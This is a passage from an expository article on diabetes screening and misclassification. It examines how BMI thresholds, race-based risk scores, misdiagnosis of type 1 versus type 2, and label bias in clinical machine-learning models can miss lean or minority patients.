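The ranges are wide, and the Task Force's suggested BMI threshold of 23 for Asian Americans is at the upper end of the range for that group. For Black and Hispanic Americans, using the central estimates would mean testing nearly everyone from the age of 35, because few adults have a BMI below 18.5. That is almost the same as the American Diabetes Association's rule.

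Among people aged 35 to 70 with a normal BMI, diabetes affected 13.0% of Asian Americans, 10.0% of Black Americans and 3.5% of White Americans. These figures include people who already had a diagnosis, so a screening programme would find new cases at lower rates.

The lower thresholds seem to correct for different things in different groups. In scans by Lin and colleagues, a BMI cutoff of 30 missed most Asian adults with excess fat, so BMI understates their body fat and probably their risk. The same cutoff identified 88% of Black adults with excess fat, more than in any other group, so undetected fat cannot easily explain why Black Americans have more diabetes at the same BMI. The Task Force attributes most group disparities to social factors, such as income and access to healthy food, but says body composition may play a part in Asian people.

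A threshold for a whole ethnic group is also imprecise. "Asian American" covers people with origins as different as Japan and Pakistan, and Aggarwal and colleagues had too few participants to examine differences within groups.

### Risk scores that fit one group better than another

Risk scores with several features can have the same problem as a single BMI cut-off. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues, 2023) compared three American scores in Black and White adults. Two of them, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score and the ARIC model, predict who will develop diabetes over the following years. The third, the Prediabetes Risk Test, is the main screening questionnaire in the United States and the same test that missed 23.3% of cases in UK Biobank.

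The researchers calculated average predictions for 9,987 NHANES participants surveyed between 1999 and 2010, and compared them with national rates of new diabetes. For people surveyed in 1999–2000, the Framingham score predicted that 7% of White adults and 6% of Black adults would develop diabetes within eight years. The national figures were 5% and 8%, so the score wrongly placed White adults at higher risk than Black adults. Its developers built it with data from a population that was 99% White.

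The ARIC model overestimated risk by a factor of 2.31 for White adults and 1.22 for Black adults. For the Prediabetes Risk Test, the factors were 9.51 and 5.05, partly because the test also screens for prediabetes and flags about half the population. With both scores, the factor for White adults was about 1.9 times the factor for Black adults. This is surprising because the ARIC model includes race and raises the predicted risk of Black patients, while the Prediabetes Risk Test does not include race. Including race in a model evidently does not guarantee good calibration in a new population.

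Cronjé and colleagues could not follow the participants to see who developed diabetes, so they compared group averages and could not test how well the scores rank individuals. The Black participants had a higher average BMI than the White participants, but were younger and had lower triglycerides. Cronjé and colleagues suggested that the scores miss social causes of diabetes and proposed adding features such as education and health literacy.

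### Whether to include race in the model

The more direct remedy is to add race and ethnicity as features. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, using data on about 18,000 adults from the same NHANES years that Aggarwal and colleagues used. A model that used only age and BMI was badly calibrated for several groups. Among Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes, and among White Americans with a predicted risk of 2%, slightly under 1.5% did.

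Adding race and ethnicity largely corrected these errors. Coots and colleagues found that a model without race was still miscalibrated when it included waist size, family history, income, health insurance and food security. This is evidence against the idea that a few social features can take the place of race, although the model did not include education or health literacy.

Better calibration helps patients only if it changes decisions, so the researchers also estimated the practical benefit of adding race to the model. They set the cost of a test at 1 and the benefit of finding a case at 70. Testing a person with risk p is worth 70p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/70, or about 1.4%. If a test costs $100, including the patient's time, adding race gains an average of only $1.50 per person.

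The gain is small because both models lead to the same decision for most people (84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black Americans). People whose decision changes usually have a risk near the threshold, where the value of a test is close to its cost. For example, an Asian American with a predicted risk of 1% and a true risk of 2% misses a test with a net value of 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4, or $40.

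Asian Americans would gain more than the average, nearly $8 per person. Only 16% of them would receive different advice, so the gain is about $48 for each person affected. For Black and Hispanic Americans, the gain would be close to zero.

That last result seems to contradict the very low BMI thresholds that Aggarwal and colleagues calculated for these groups because the two studies start from different rules. The Task Force applies the same BMI cut-off at ages 35 and 68, whereas a lean older person can qualify for a test under a model that uses both age and BMI. Letting age compensate for a low BMI may therefore provide some of the benefit of ethnic thresholds.

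Coots and colleagues point out that their conclusion depends on everyone above the threshold getting a test. If a health service could test only the half of the population at highest risk, the threshold would rise to about 6%. People just below it would lose a test that was clearly worth having, and the benefit of including race would be roughly ten times as large for minorities. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) also expect a larger benefit when care is rationed. Their article, *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, covers heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer instead of diabetes.

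Opponents of using race as a feature worry that a calculator that raises someone's estimated risk because they are Black can suggest to doctors and patients that the difference is biological and fixed, even if it comes from poverty or poor access to care. They also worry that it may add to stigma and reduce trust. Using race can be difficult in practice too. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes a heart-risk calculator that asked whether the patient was "Black, White, or other", so the doctor had to guess or ask.

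Defenders of using race answer that a model without it does not treat everyone equally if it underestimates the risk of some groups. In their view, race stands for a mixture of social, cultural and biological influences that the model cannot otherwise account for. This makes race a proxy that, like BMI, can improve predictions on average and still be wrong about many individuals.

According to the American Diabetes Association, about 11% of Black Americans carry a genetic variant that can lower HbA1c by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points, so some people with diabetes may test below the diagnostic threshold of 6.5%. Adjusting every Black patient's result would be wrong for most of them, who do not carry the variant. Measuring glucose directly avoids the problem, and the Association warns against using race as a stand-in for poorly understood genetic differences.

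Testing everyone above a certain age requires neither BMI nor race. Young and colleagues concluded that this is the only reliable way to find undiagnosed diabetes unless risk scores improve, especially for people with a low BMI. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common undiagnosed diabetes is. If finding a case is worth 70 tests, as Coots and colleagues assumed, the 98 tests per case in UK Biobank are too many. But UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the general population. Two earlier British studies, which measured glucose instead of HbA1c, found undiagnosed diabetes in 2.8% and 4.5% of middle-aged and older adults. At those rates, a clinic would need about 36 or 22 tests to find each case.

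## Adults given the wrong type of diabetes

A blood test that detects diabetes does not show which type a patient has. Doctors usually infer the type from age, weight and symptoms, and a high BMI can lead them to overlook type 1.

The type matters because people with type 1 risk ketoacidosis without insulin. Thomas and colleagues add that patients with unrecognised type 1 miss help that health services often restrict to type 1, such as insulin pumps, continuous glucose monitors and training in matching insulin doses to meals.

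In *Diabetic Ketoacidosis at Diagnosis is Associated With Adverse Long‐Term Glycaemic Trajectories*, Pollis, Boscari and colleagues (2026) studied 517 adults with type 1 diabetes at a clinic in Padua. Of these, 21.7% had ketoacidosis at diagnosis, and the share rose from 13.2% in 2000–2008 to 34.6% after 2016. In the years after diagnosis, patients who had had ketoacidosis had higher HbA1c than the others and a 61% higher rate of retinopathy, a form of eye damage. The researchers did not examine whether doctors had first mistaken the disease for type 2, so the results do not measure the harm from misdiagnosis.

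### Age, BMI and base rates

Type 1 begins at a fairly constant rate throughout the first six decades of life, but type 2 becomes much more common with age. Thomas and Jones (2023), in *The challenges of identifying and studying type 1 diabetes in adults*, show how this changes what a low BMI means. They use the standard formula for the chance that a patient with a given feature has the disease:

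chance = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

In adults with recently diagnosed diabetes, a BMI below 25 had a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 90% for type 1. In Scottish data, type 1 accounts for 96% of diabetes diagnosed before the age of 20, but only 1% of diabetes diagnosed at 50 or over. If BMI is equally informative at all ages, a patient with a BMI below 25 has a 99% chance of having type 1 if diagnosed before 20, but a 5% chance if diagnosed at 50 or over.

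The same percentages give these numbers for 10,000 people diagnosed at 50 or over.

| | BMI below 25 | BMI of 25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 55 | 45 |
| Type 2 | 990 | 8,910 |
| Chance of type 1 | 5.3% | 0.5% |

A doctor who always assumes type 2 will misdiagnose 100 of these people. Testing only the lean patients would take 1,045 tests and still miss the 45 heavier people with type 1.

Symptoms do not reliably identify type 1 in older patients. By the same calculation, a patient aged 50 or over has only a 3% chance of type 1 if they have lost weight and a 2% chance if they have very high blood glucose. Thomas and Jones point out that atypical type 2 may be more common in adults than classic type 1, because type 2 is so much more common overall.

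### Type 1 treated as type 2

Thomas and colleagues identified the 123 people with late-onset type 1 among 583 people in south-west England who were diagnosed after 30 and used insulin. Under British guidance, being under 50 at diagnosis or having a BMI below 25 suggested type 1. These criteria identified 81% of the people with type 1, but 59% of those with type 2 also met at least one of them (a specificity of 41%). The 45-year-old man with a BMI of 32 would meet the age criterion, but a man of 55 with the same BMI would meet neither.

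Of the people with late-onset type 1, 38% did not receive insulin at diagnosis. These patients started it a median of 12 months later. Years afterwards, 47% of them still told researchers they had type 2.

Only 41% of these patients had a BMI below 25, but the researchers measured BMI a median of 13 years after diagnosis, and some patients may have been thinner when a doctor first had to decide on the type. The 55% sensitivity that Thomas and Jones used is probably a better guide to BMI at diagnosis, because it comes from patients who had been diagnosed a median of five months earlier. It still means that 45% of adults with new type 1 diabetes have a BMI of 25 or more.

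Hope, Wienand-Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Classification Guidelines for Diabetes in patients treated with insulin*, studied 601 white European adults who used insulin and had had diabetes for at least five years. BMI at diagnosis distinguished type 1 from type 2 with an AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.72 for BMI at the time of the study. Age at diagnosis did better (0.871), as did the time between diagnosis and starting insulin (0.904). That last result is partly circular, because the researchers' definition of type 1 required insulin treatment within three years of diagnosis.

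Hope and colleagues also tried adding BMI to British criteria based on age and time to insulin. This generally classified more people with type 2 correctly but markedly fewer people with type 1.

Insulin is often delayed in the United States too. Kahkoska, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Delayed Insulin Initiation by Age at Diagnosis in US Adults*, used a national survey that included 1,112 adults with type 1 diabetes. They counted insulin as delayed if it began at least six months after diagnosis, and found a delay in about 15–25% of people diagnosed before 30 and 48–58% of those diagnosed later.

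Misdiagnosis is only one possible reason for starting insulin late. Some adults with type 1 continue to make insulin for a while and may not need injections at first, and the survey could not distinguish them from people with the wrong diagnosis. Kahkoska and colleagues also relied on self-report, counting people as having type 1 if they reported that diagnosis and used insulin. In earlier research, this definition had a sensitivity of 91.6% and a specificity of 98.9%. Even so, if 5% of adults with diabetes have type 1, nearly a fifth of those who meet the definition actually have type 2. People with type 2 often start insulin late, so including them would make delays in treating type 1 look more common than they are. The survey also leaves out people with type 1 who still believe they have type 2.

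Slow-onset disease is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Thomas and Jones describe a study that defined type 1 diabetes as having at least two types of antibody, whatever the doctor's diagnosis. Patients diagnosed after 35 had similar symptoms, glucose levels and rates of ketoacidosis to younger adults, and their insulin production fell about as fast. Yet they were much less likely to receive a type 1 diagnosis or start insulin.

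### How heavy are adults with autoimmune diabetes?

A recent Spanish study suggests that many adults with autoimmune diabetes are overweight. Vich-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Appropriate Classification of Adult-Onset Diabetes Mellitus*, tested 1,006 primary care patients in Madrid who were at least 30 and had been diagnosed with diabetes within the previous four years. They found antibodies against the insulin-producing tissue in 7.56%. These patients had a mean BMI of 28.3, compared with 30.9 for the rest, and about a third had obesity. Vich-Pérez and colleagues warned that doctors who suspect autoimmune diabetes only in patients with a low BMI would miss many cases.

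The warning is reasonable, but the study probably overstates how heavy these patients are. It tested for two antibodies and counted a positive result on either as autoimmune diabetes. If each test had a false-positive rate of 2.5%, as with the cut-offs used by Lynam and colleagues, nearly 50 of the 76 positive results could be false. The patients who needed insulin within six months, who are more likely to have true type 1, had a mean BMI of only 24.2, but nearly a third of this small group had a BMI of 25 or more.

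Genetic data need similar care, because most adults with a high genetic risk of type 1 diabetes probably have type 2. In *Frequency and phenotype of type 1 diabetes in the first six decades*, over 90% of people diagnosed in middle age with a high genetic score had type 2, again because type 2 is so much more common. U.S. Medicine reported on a study of about 109,600 American veterans with adult-onset diabetes. Most of those with a high genetic risk of type 1 were diagnosed at 40 or over, and this group probably consisted mostly of people with type 2. Their mean BMI was 32.3, similar to that of patients with type 2.

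### Type 2 treated as type 1, and rarer types

Doctors also mistake type 2 diabetes for type 1. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, about 30% of people who received insulin at diagnosis had type 2. Hope and colleagues found that 37 of 66 people (56%) diagnosed at 35 or over who started insulin immediately had type 2. The figures differ partly because Hope and colleagues counted people with intermediate insulin production as having type 2, while Thomas and colleagues excluded them.

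Some adults wrongly diagnosed with type 1 inject insulin for years without needing it. Thomas and Jones cite a British clinic that measured C-peptide in everyone with a diagnosis of adult-onset type 1. The results changed the diagnosis for 11%, and about a quarter of those patients stopped insulin. Hope and colleagues nevertheless regard wrongly diagnosing type 1 as the safer error, because withholding insulin from someone who needs it can be fatal.

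A few patients have neither of the main types, or have an unusual form of type 2:

- Monogenic diabetes results from a change in a single gene and often begins in youth. In data used to test a calculator for it, described in *Updating a clinical prediction model for identifying monogenic diabetes*, it affected 5 of 940 young-onset patients who needed insulin early and 15 of 85 who did not.
- Ketosis-prone diabetes can begin with ketoacidosis even though the patient still makes insulin and may later manage without injections. In one multi-ethnic American group cited by Thomas and Jones, 60% of adults with ketoacidosis had preserved C-peptide.
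- Malnutrition-related diabetes affects very thin people who make too little insulin but do not have the immune attack that causes type 1.

A model that can only output type 1 or type 2 will misclassify many of these patients. Low BMI makes misclassification more likely in malnutrition-related diabetes because it suggests type 1.

### A model that searches for misdiagnosed type 1

A computer could search medical records for patients whose type 1 diabetes may have been misdiagnosed as type 2. Cheheltani and colleagues built a model for this in 2022 from American records. According to the review *Harnessing Machine Learning, a Subset of Artificial Intelligence, for Early Detection*, the model had an AUC of 0.81, and its main predictors were age, weight or BMI, past treatment and blood glucose.

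In *Deploying machine learning models in clinical settings*, Brusini, Lee and colleagues (2025) adapted this model for regular use. They retrained it on the national records of 2.4 million adults with a type 2 diagnosis, using XGBoost and 347 features. They divided each patient's history into overlapping windows, starting a new one every two months. In each window, the model used past records to predict whether a type 1 diagnosis or a positive antibody test would appear in the next two years. Patients whose records continued to show type 2 were the comparison group.

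The researchers then tested the model on data from hospitals and clinics around Philadelphia, where only 0.56% of windows led to a type 1 diagnosis or positive antibody test. They compared it with a version trained only on the Philadelphia data.

| | National model | Retrained locally |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.751 | 0.774 |
| Precision at 5% sensitivity | 25.5% | 35.4% |
| Precision at 10% sensitivity | 14.6% | 18.3% |

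At 10% sensitivity, the local model flags five or six windows for each one that leads to a type 1 diagnosis or positive antibody test. About 179 randomly chosen windows would be needed to find one. This is a large improvement for a clinic that can review only a few records, but the model still misses 90% of cases. Brusini and colleagues chose this threshold for a trial at two health organisations because it suited the number of patients staff there could check.

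BMI was among the five most important features in the national model, along with age and insulin prescriptions. According to Breakthrough T1D, the charity that helped develop the original model, the model rates type 1 as more likely in patients who are younger and have a lower weight and BMI. But in the national data, the median BMI was 30.0 for windows that led to a type 1 diagnosis or positive antibody test, compared with 32.3 for the others. At least half of the cases with a recorded BMI therefore met the usual definition of obesity.

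Some of these patients may not have type 1, since a diagnosis code can be wrong. Thomas and colleagues used C-peptide to confirm late-onset type 1 in a group of British patients whose median BMI was only 25.9. The difference could also reflect higher obesity rates in the United States.

Local retraining seems to have increased the influence of body size. Weight and recorded diagnoses of obesity became two of the most important feature types, while HbA1c and insulin prescriptions became less important. Brusini and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the Philadelphia data. Among the 50 institutions that supplied 95% of the diagnoses, 88% shared vital signs such as weight, but only 48% shared laboratory results. A model cannot use a high HbA1c to offset a high BMI if the HbA1c result is missing.

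None of this proves that the model fails for heavy patients, since a high BMI may lower a patient's score only slightly and frequent insulin prescriptions could make up for it. But the threshold is so strict that even a small reduction could matter. An overall sensitivity of 10% could mean that the model finds 10% of cases in both the lighter and heavier halves of patients, or 20% in the lighter half and none in the heavier half. Brusini and colleagues did not report sensitivity by BMI, and their plans for checking fairness mention ethnicity and age but not weight.

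The labels can also be wrong, because a heavy patient misdiagnosed with type 2 counts as a correct case if the doctor never reconsiders the diagnosis. Some datasets explicitly tie the label to weight. In *Early-Onset Diabetes in Lahore and Kasur Districts of Punjab*, for example, doctors assigned the type partly by body build.

### What antibody and C-peptide tests add

Antibodies are evidence of the immune attack itself. The most common test looks for antibodies to GAD, an enzyme found in the insulin-producing cells. Shao, Scheideman and colleagues (2026) combined 19 studies of 11,760 people in *Accuracy of glutamic acid decarboxylase antibodies* and found that the test had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 93% for adult-onset type 1. A positive result multiplies the odds of type 1 by 7.3, and a negative one by 0.51.

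The table applies these figures to three groups, assuming that the test works equally well in each. The starting chances for the first two groups come from the earlier calculation, and the starting chance for the last group comes from a British estimate cited by Thomas and Jones.

| | Chance of type 1 before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed at 50 or over, BMI of 25 or more | 0.5% | 4% | 0.3% |
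| Diagnosed at 50 or over, BMI below 25 | 5% | 28% | 3% |
| Diagnosed after 30, treated as type 2, but on insulin within three years | 25% | 71% | 15% |

If a heavy older patient has no other sign of type 1, type 2 remains far more likely even after a positive antibody test. Thomas and Jones therefore advise against routine antibody testing in people who appear to have type 2. This is compatible with the American Diabetes Association's advice that obesity should not rule out a test, because a heavy patient may have other signs of type 1, such as rapid weight loss or ketoacidosis. Two or more types of antibody are much stronger evidence and usually confirm type 1 even when it seemed unlikely.

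Adding antibody results to a model can reduce the number of cases it misses. At a threshold of 50%, adding the GAD antibody to the two-feature model of Lynam and colleagues raised its sensitivity from 49% to 66%. A second antibody raised it to 69% and a genetic risk score to 74%, while specificity stayed at 97–98%. Among 71 people who were hard to classify because they were diagnosed when aged 25 to 35 and had a BMI between 25 and 35, age, BMI and antibodies together gave an AUC of 0.89, which rose to 0.95 with the genetic score.

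C-peptide shows how much insulin the body still makes, but it is most useful later in the disease. Thomas and Jones explain that people with new type 1 may still make a substantial amount of insulin, particularly if they have obesity, before production falls quickly. A normal result at diagnosis could therefore falsely reassure the 45-year-old man's doctor. After three years, a level below about 200 pmol/L indicates that the patient needs the treatment used for type 1, a persistent level above 600 is consistent with type 2, and levels in between are inconclusive.

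Many doctors cannot order either test. Vich-Pérez and colleagues report that primary care doctors in Madrid have no access to them, so they rely mainly on age, weight and symptoms.

Thomas and Jones recommend testing anyone with apparent type 2 diabetes who needs insulin within three years of diagnosis. This rule works for both heavy and lean patients because it does not depend on BMI. But it identifies people only after other treatment has failed, and some may develop ketoacidosis before then.

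## How medical records teach the proxy and strengthen it

A model trained on medical records also learns doctors' mistakes, such as a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in a heavy man with type 1. A systematic difference between the recorded answer and the truth is called label bias. Random mistakes tend to make every feature look less informative, but mistakes that depend on BMI can make BMI look more informative than it is.

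### Diagnoses based partly on body build

In *Early-Onset Diabetes in Lahore and Kasur Districts of Punjab*, published in October 2026, body build helped to determine the label for diabetes type. The study covered 856 patients at five Pakistani hospitals, all diagnosed with diabetes by the age of 40. Antibody, C-peptide and genetic tests were not routinely available, so doctors judged the type from body build, ketoacidosis at the start of the illness, and whether the patient had needed insulin from diagnosis. They classified 255 patients as having type 1.

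The researchers then fitted a logistic regression that predicted the doctors' classification from age at diagnosis, BMI and four other features. It had an AUC of 0.846 after correction for overfitting, and underweight patients had 1.95 times the odds of a type 1 label. The researchers acknowledge that label errors probably inflate both the association with underweight and the AUC, and they advise against using the model to classify patients.

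A standard test would not expose such errors. Suppose, as an extreme case, that doctors diagnosed type 1 in everyone with a BMI below 25 and type 2 in everyone else. A model that used only BMI would reproduce their labels perfectly and have an AUC of 1, even on new patients of the same doctors. It would still miss 45% of adults with type 1, according to the figures that Thomas and Jones used.

Some of the labels in Lahore and Kasur look wrong. Of the patients labelled type 1, 66 (26%) were taking only tablets, although the participants had had diabetes for about six years on average. Few people with type 1 can manage that long without insulin.

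BMI had little influence on this model, however. Age at diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.798, and overweight and obesity had no clear association with the label after adjustment for age and the other features. The association with underweight was no longer statistically significant in several alternative analyses. The study is good evidence that doctors use body build to assign labels, but weak evidence about how much this distorts a model.

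### Cases that nobody tests for

Models that predict whether someone has diabetes usually depend on labels from blood tests, which many people never have. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examined the common practice of counting untested patients as healthy. The recorded label is then

ỹ = y × t,

where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and t is 1 if the patient has had the test. An untested patient with diabetes gets the same label, 0, as a healthy person. Developers accept this because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for everyone else.

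Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for a difference between people at the same risk. Testing one group less can be reasonable if its risk is lower. In MIMIC-IV, a widely used American hospital dataset, they found that Black patients were significantly less likely than White patients to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This difference does not prove undertesting, because the two groups may have had different medical needs.

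For BMI, the best evidence comes from UK Biobank, where Young and colleagues followed people with undiagnosed diabetes. After adjustment for HbA1c, age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, those with a BMI of 30 or more were diagnosed at a 25% higher rate than those with a lower BMI (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% interval 1.12 to 1.39). More frequent testing of heavier people is a plausible explanation, but the researchers measured time to diagnosis, not doctors' decisions to test. Half of the undiagnosed people waited more than 2.2 years for a diagnosis, and training data drawn from their records during that time would have labelled them as healthy.

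Slower diagnosis in lighter people does not necessarily mean that the records exaggerate the effect of BMI. The table uses the published counts from the same study.

| | BMI below 30 | BMI of 30 or more | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes already diagnosed | 4.8% | 14.7% | 3.1 |
| Diagnosed or found by the study's HbA1c test | 5.3% | 16.9% | 3.2 |
| Share of all cases undiagnosed | 9.8% | 13.1% | 1.3 |

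On these figures, the records slightly understate the difference between heavier and lighter people. One possible reason is that heavier people develop diabetes more often, so more of them are in the early, undiagnosed stage at any time. People may also lose weight after a diagnosis, which moves some recorded cases into the lower BMI group.

Whether missing labels harm a model also depends on whose labels are missing. Chang and colleagues simulated two groups of patients, trained models on the incomplete labels and scored them against patients' true disease status. The difference in AUC between the groups grew when doctors undertested the high-risk group, but stayed at 0.01 or less when they undertested the low-risk group, even when nearly all of that group's cases went unrecorded.

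Because lean people are a low-risk group for type 2 diabetes, this result seems somewhat reassuring, but a similar AUC in both groups would not show whether lean people with diabetes score above the threshold for a blood test. The simulation also assumed that the same features predicted disease equally well in both groups, and that doctors missed mainly the patients at lowest risk within each group.

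Undertesting produced larger gaps in another simulation, where the relation between features and disease differed between the groups. That simulation may be closer to diabetes, where a doctor who uses weight to decide whom to test could overlook even lean people at high risk, such as those who make too little insulin.

Records can also leave lean people out entirely. In *Use of Non-invasive Parameters and Machine-Learning Algorithms for Predicting Future Risk*, Farran, AlWotayan and colleagues (2019) started with health records for about 149,000 Kuwaitis, but only 1,837 had complete data, including a BMI measurement well before any diagnosis of diabetes. Only about 220 of these people (12.1%) had a normal weight. They explain that doctors tend to check BMI when they suspect obesity or a related illness. Obesity is also very common in Kuwait, so selective measurement accounts for only part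 of the shortage.

A shortage of lean people leaves a model with few examples from which to learn other signs of diabetes, though it does not by itself bias the effect of BMI. The lean people in the records may also be unusual, because something prompted a doctor to weigh them. Some results suggest that the selection distorted other features. In the model predicting diabetes over the next three years, people with high blood pressure had about 0.57 times the odds of developing it, although high blood pressure normally goes with a higher risk. People without diabetes were in the records because they had sought care for other illnesses, which may have made high blood pressure unusually common among them.

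### When the blood test finds fewer lean cases

Testing everyone would not remove label bias if the test worked less well in lean people. In *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy*, Chang Villacreses, Karnchanasorn and colleagues (2021) studied 10,416 American adults without a diabetes diagnosis. Each had an HbA1c test, a fasting glucose test and a two-hour glucose test. The researchers counted people as having diabetes if either glucose result was in the diabetic range, and defined sensitivity as the share of these people whose HbA1c was at least 6.5%.

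Sensitivity was 25.9% overall, 7.2% in people with a BMI below 22.5 and 46.0% in those with a BMI of 37.5 or more. The lowest figure is based on six detected cases out of 51. Its published interval, 7.14% to 7.27%, is far too narrow for so few people, since the unweighted count is compatible with a sensitivity of about 5% to 23%. Sensitivity did not rise steadily with BMI between the lowest and highest groups.

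Combining the BMI groups gives a more reliable comparison. The counts below are unweighted, so they describe the participants and not the whole American population.

| | BMI below 30 | BMI of 30 or more | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 6,878 | 3,538 | |
| Diabetes by either glucose test | 423 (6.2%) | 386 (10.9%) | 1.8 |
| Diabetes by HbA1c | 93 (1.4%) | 177 (5.0%) | 3.7 |

HbA1c identified 17% of the glucose-defined cases among participants with a BMI below 30 and 37% among those with a BMI of 30 or higher. Using HbA1c to define the label therefore doubles the apparent effect of obesity, even though every participant had all the tests.

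The finding that HbA1c misses three quarters of diabetes cases applies only to people without an existing diagnosis, and many of their cases were mild. About 60% of the people whom HbA1c missed had a high result only on the two-hour test. Each person had each test only once, whereas a diagnosis usually requires two abnormal results. The difference by BMI may partly reflect milder disease in lighter people, in which case HbA1c still detects many of the patients who most need treatment.

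### Health costs in place of health needs

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' medical costs. The researchers studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

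The algorithm's cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, lower trust and discrimination as possible reasons for the lower costs.

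The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Removing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm was biased even though it did not use race as a feature.

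The researchers then trained new models that differed only in the label they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Each model also predicted the other's label reasonably well, so checking overall accuracy would have done little to reveal the bias. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs and health, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

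A recorded diagnosis of diabetes has a similar weakness, because it depends on both the disease and the care a person has received.

### How the distortion can grow

If a clinic uses a model to decide whom to test and later retrains it on the results, a biased label can become more biased. Chang and colleagues call this a feedback loop. Doctors undertest a group, and the model learns to predict little disease in that group. Doctors then test the group even less because of the low scores, and the next set of records contains even fewer cases.

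For example, suppose diabetes affects 4% of 10,000 lean people and 10% of 10,000 heavier people. Doctors test 30% of the lean people and 70% of the heavier people, choosing at random within each group, and the records count untested people as healthy. A model trained on these records then leads the clinic to test 15% of the lean people and 85% of the heavier people in a new population with the same true rates.

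| | Lean | Heavier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of diabetes | 4% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Recorded rate, before the model | 1.2% | 7% | 5.8 |
| Recorded rate, with the model | 0.6% | 8.5% | 14 |

The true difference between the groups has not changed, but a model retrained on the new records would estimate that heavier people have 14 times the risk.

The clinic still does 10,000 tests but now finds 910 cases instead of 820, which could look like progress to the clinic. However, missed cases among lean people rise from 280 to 340. The bias also hides the value of testing lean people. Under the assumptions Coots and colleagues made, a test is worthwhile when the risk is above about 1.4%. Lean people's true risk is well above that level, but their recorded risk is below it even before the clinic uses the model.

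The loop weakens if missed cases eventually reach the records. In UK Biobank, 88% of the people with undiagnosed diabetes received a diagnosis during about seven years of follow-up. A developer who waits that long before assigning labels will recover many cases that would be missing after one or two years. If the clinic never retrains the model, the loop cannot strengthen the model's bias, although the model can still direct tests away from lean people.

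Obermeyer and colleagues observed two steps of the loop in a deployed system, though for race and health costs instead of BMI. The algorithm had learned from a biased label, and its scores strongly influenced which patients received extra care. The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the same number of patients had been chosen at random at each score level, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness at each level had been chosen.

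The evidence that heavier people are diagnosed sooner comes from ordinary care, not from a clinic following a model. Retraining is the least certain step in the loop. Chang and colleagues present the complete loop as a hypothesis, and their simulations do not feed a model's decisions back into new training data. Obermeyer and colleagues did not follow their algorithm through retraining either. The increase from 5.8 to 14 therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of what happens in clinics.

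### Treating a diagnosis as an imperfect sign

One way to correct the labels is to model how people with diabetes get diagnosed. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, modeled how diagnosis varies with health insurance. They cite estimates that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured ones. A standard model trained on diagnoses underestimates risk for both groups, especially uninsured people.

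Their measurement model gives each person an unobserved severity, which depends on features such as age and BMI and on chance. A person has diabetes if

severity ≥ 0,

but has a diagnosis only if

severity ≥ t + e,

where t is higher for uninsured people and e is a small random amount that allows for personal differences, such as willingness to see a doctor. The model learns from the diagnoses but predicts the chance that severity is at least 0. An uninsured person without a diagnosis therefore no longer counts as certainly healthy.

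In NHANES data, the method's predictions closely matched the true rates of diabetes in both insured and uninsured people. Accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, but a model trained on the true disease status did about as well (86.1%).

Diagnoses alone are not enough to determine t, because a low recorded rate could mean either little disease or little testing. Mikhaeil and colleagues calculated t from published estimates of undiagnosed diabetes for roughly the same years. Where such estimates are missing, they recommend trying a range of values for t to see how much the predictions change.

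In the invented population, the correction divides each group's recorded rate by the share of its cases that the records contain. Before the clinic uses the model, the records contain 30% of lean cases and 70% of heavier ones, so the true rates are 1.2% / 0.3 = 4% and 7% / 0.7 = 10%. If the developer wrongly believes that the records contain half of all lean cases, the estimate for lean people is 2.4%. The shares also change with testing. Once the clinic tests only 15% of lean people, their recorded rate falls to 0.6%, and dividing by the old share of 0.3 gives 2%, half the true rate.

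Other remedies avoid estimating these shares directly. A developer can train only on tested people, which recovers the true rates in the invented population because doctors there choose whom to test at random within each group. Real doctors may test lean people mainly when they have symptoms, and a model that leaves out those symptoms would then overestimate the risk for other lean people. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes estimating provisional labels for untested patients instead of counting them all as healthy.

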